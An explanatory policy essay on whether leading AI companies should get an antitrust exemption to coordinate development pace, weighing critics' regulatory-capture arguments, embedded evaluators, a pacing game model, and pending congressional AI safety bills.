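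### Is the exemption a ruse?

In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, legal writers Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and offer their own way to structure safety talks "until real leadership arrives in Washington". The request has grown since Amodei asked for a narrow waiver. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad one. Companies allowed to discuss the timing of their models could easily go on to discuss prices. Altman weakened the case for an exemption by saying that OpenAI could start without one.

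The lawsuit that customers filed six days after Amodei's essay is the best evidence that the companies did not invent the legal risk, even if they would also like an exemption for other reasons.

In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed an exemption but thought government guidance would be useful. Companies could describe a planned agreement to the Justice Department, which would state in a "business review letter" whether it intended to sue. One expert opposed an exemption because industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another warned that if agencies start balancing competition against safety, they may have to balance it against any fashionable goal.

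Such a letter would reassure companies about legal action by the Justice Department, but it would not stop private customers from suing. It would therefore suit an agreement on testing methods better than one that plainly limits how fast companies develop AI.

### Who should set the pace?

Dave Karpf, who studies the manifestos of technology executives, objects less to a slower pace than to letting the industry choose it. Amodei's embedded evaluators are modeled on banking, where supervisors work inside companies because the government requires it. Without that requirement, Karpf expects something closer to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed. He expects evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the Anthropic employees at the next desk to eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic.

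Anthropic addressed part of this in October, when it gave six people from the evaluation nonprofit METR access to its work. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can require narrow redactions but cannot veto their reports. The arrangement doesn't solve the problem of pay, and Anthropic could still end it because it is voluntary.

Karpf's claim that Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself is harder to defend. Three months earlier, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) had reported Amodei's call for mandatory testing and for government power to stop dangerous models. His November proposals would also legally require embedded evaluators, a requirement Karpf said was missing. But a company can influence a law by writing the first draft. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that a leaked bill drafted by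 Anthropic would have overridden so much state law that it was not clearly better than passing nothing.

Karpf also cites Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who thinks the agency could do more under existing law to hold companies liable for harm. But this would work mainly after something had gone wrong.

### Is it regulatory capture?

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies were using regulation for their own benefit, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, had made a similar point in September. He said that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulations and an antitrust exemption together, because the rules would keep out new competitors while the exemption let existing companies cooperate (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of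 calls for AI antitrust exemptions*).

The objection to combining safety rules with an antitrust exemption is serious, because if a safety test costs $50 million, Anthropic can easily afford it and a start-up may not be able to. But the effect depends on which companies the rules cover. A rule that applies only to the most powerful models would cost a small company nothing until it built one, and limiting how fast the leading companies advance would give the others time to catch up. Congress could also adopt the safety rules without the exemption.

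Trump made nearly the opposite objection, asking why AI leaders wanted rules that, if strong, would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". Weak rules might protect the companies from competition and very strict ones might bankrupt them, but the same rules could hardly do both. The way to check for regulatory capture is therefore to look at what a bill requires, whoever proposed it.

### A pact, an exemption or a law

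In the two-company game where a lead brings 90 percent of the prize, a company gains 31 by breaking its promise to be careful if its rival keeps the same promise. A contract with a penalty of 32 would keep both companies careful, but courts generally won't enforce a contract that violates antitrust law. An antitrust exemption could make such a contract possible. Permission to share information might be enough where pacing can last without penalties, as it sometimes can in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

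| | Voluntary agreement | Agreement with an exemption | Binding law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the pace | The companies | The companies, within the terms of the exemption | Congress and a regulator |
| Who must comply | Only those who sign | Only those who sign | Every developer the law covers |
| What a cheat risks | Bad publicity | Penalties in the contract | Government action, such as blocking a model |
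| Antitrust risk | Small for safety standards, larger for limits on speed | Small, if companies keep to the terms | None for obeying the law |
| Example | The White House accord | None yet for AI | The bills in Congress |

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals in Congress, none of them law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in what else they demand:

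- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards.
- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would make developers get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable when a model's unintended actions harm third parties. The government could also limit how fast capabilities grow.

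A separate bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development.

Approval before release would do little about Amodei's main worry, because a company can use a model to build its successor without releasing it. The SAFE AI Act's limits on growth come closer to his speed limit, but most of the bill's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would start in mid-2028, while Amodei's warning about a swarm of agents was for March to September 2027.

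The bills also need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Democrats won both houses in November, and according to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), this made strong legislation much more likely. OpenAI's December proposal for shared safety checks might partly make up for the lack of legislation, but companies that adopted it together would face the same antitrust questions.

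A temporary antitrust exemption could let AI companies coordinate until a law takes effect. In 1990, Congress gave television companies a three-year exemption to agree on guidelines about violent programs. An AI exemption could cover only safety tests and the timing of dangerous training, and require officials to attend the talks. But Senator Josh Hawley has said "there is no world" in which he would exempt such powerful companies. And a Congress with the votes to pass an exemption quickly could instead order a short delay itself, which would also bind companies that refused to sign an agreement.
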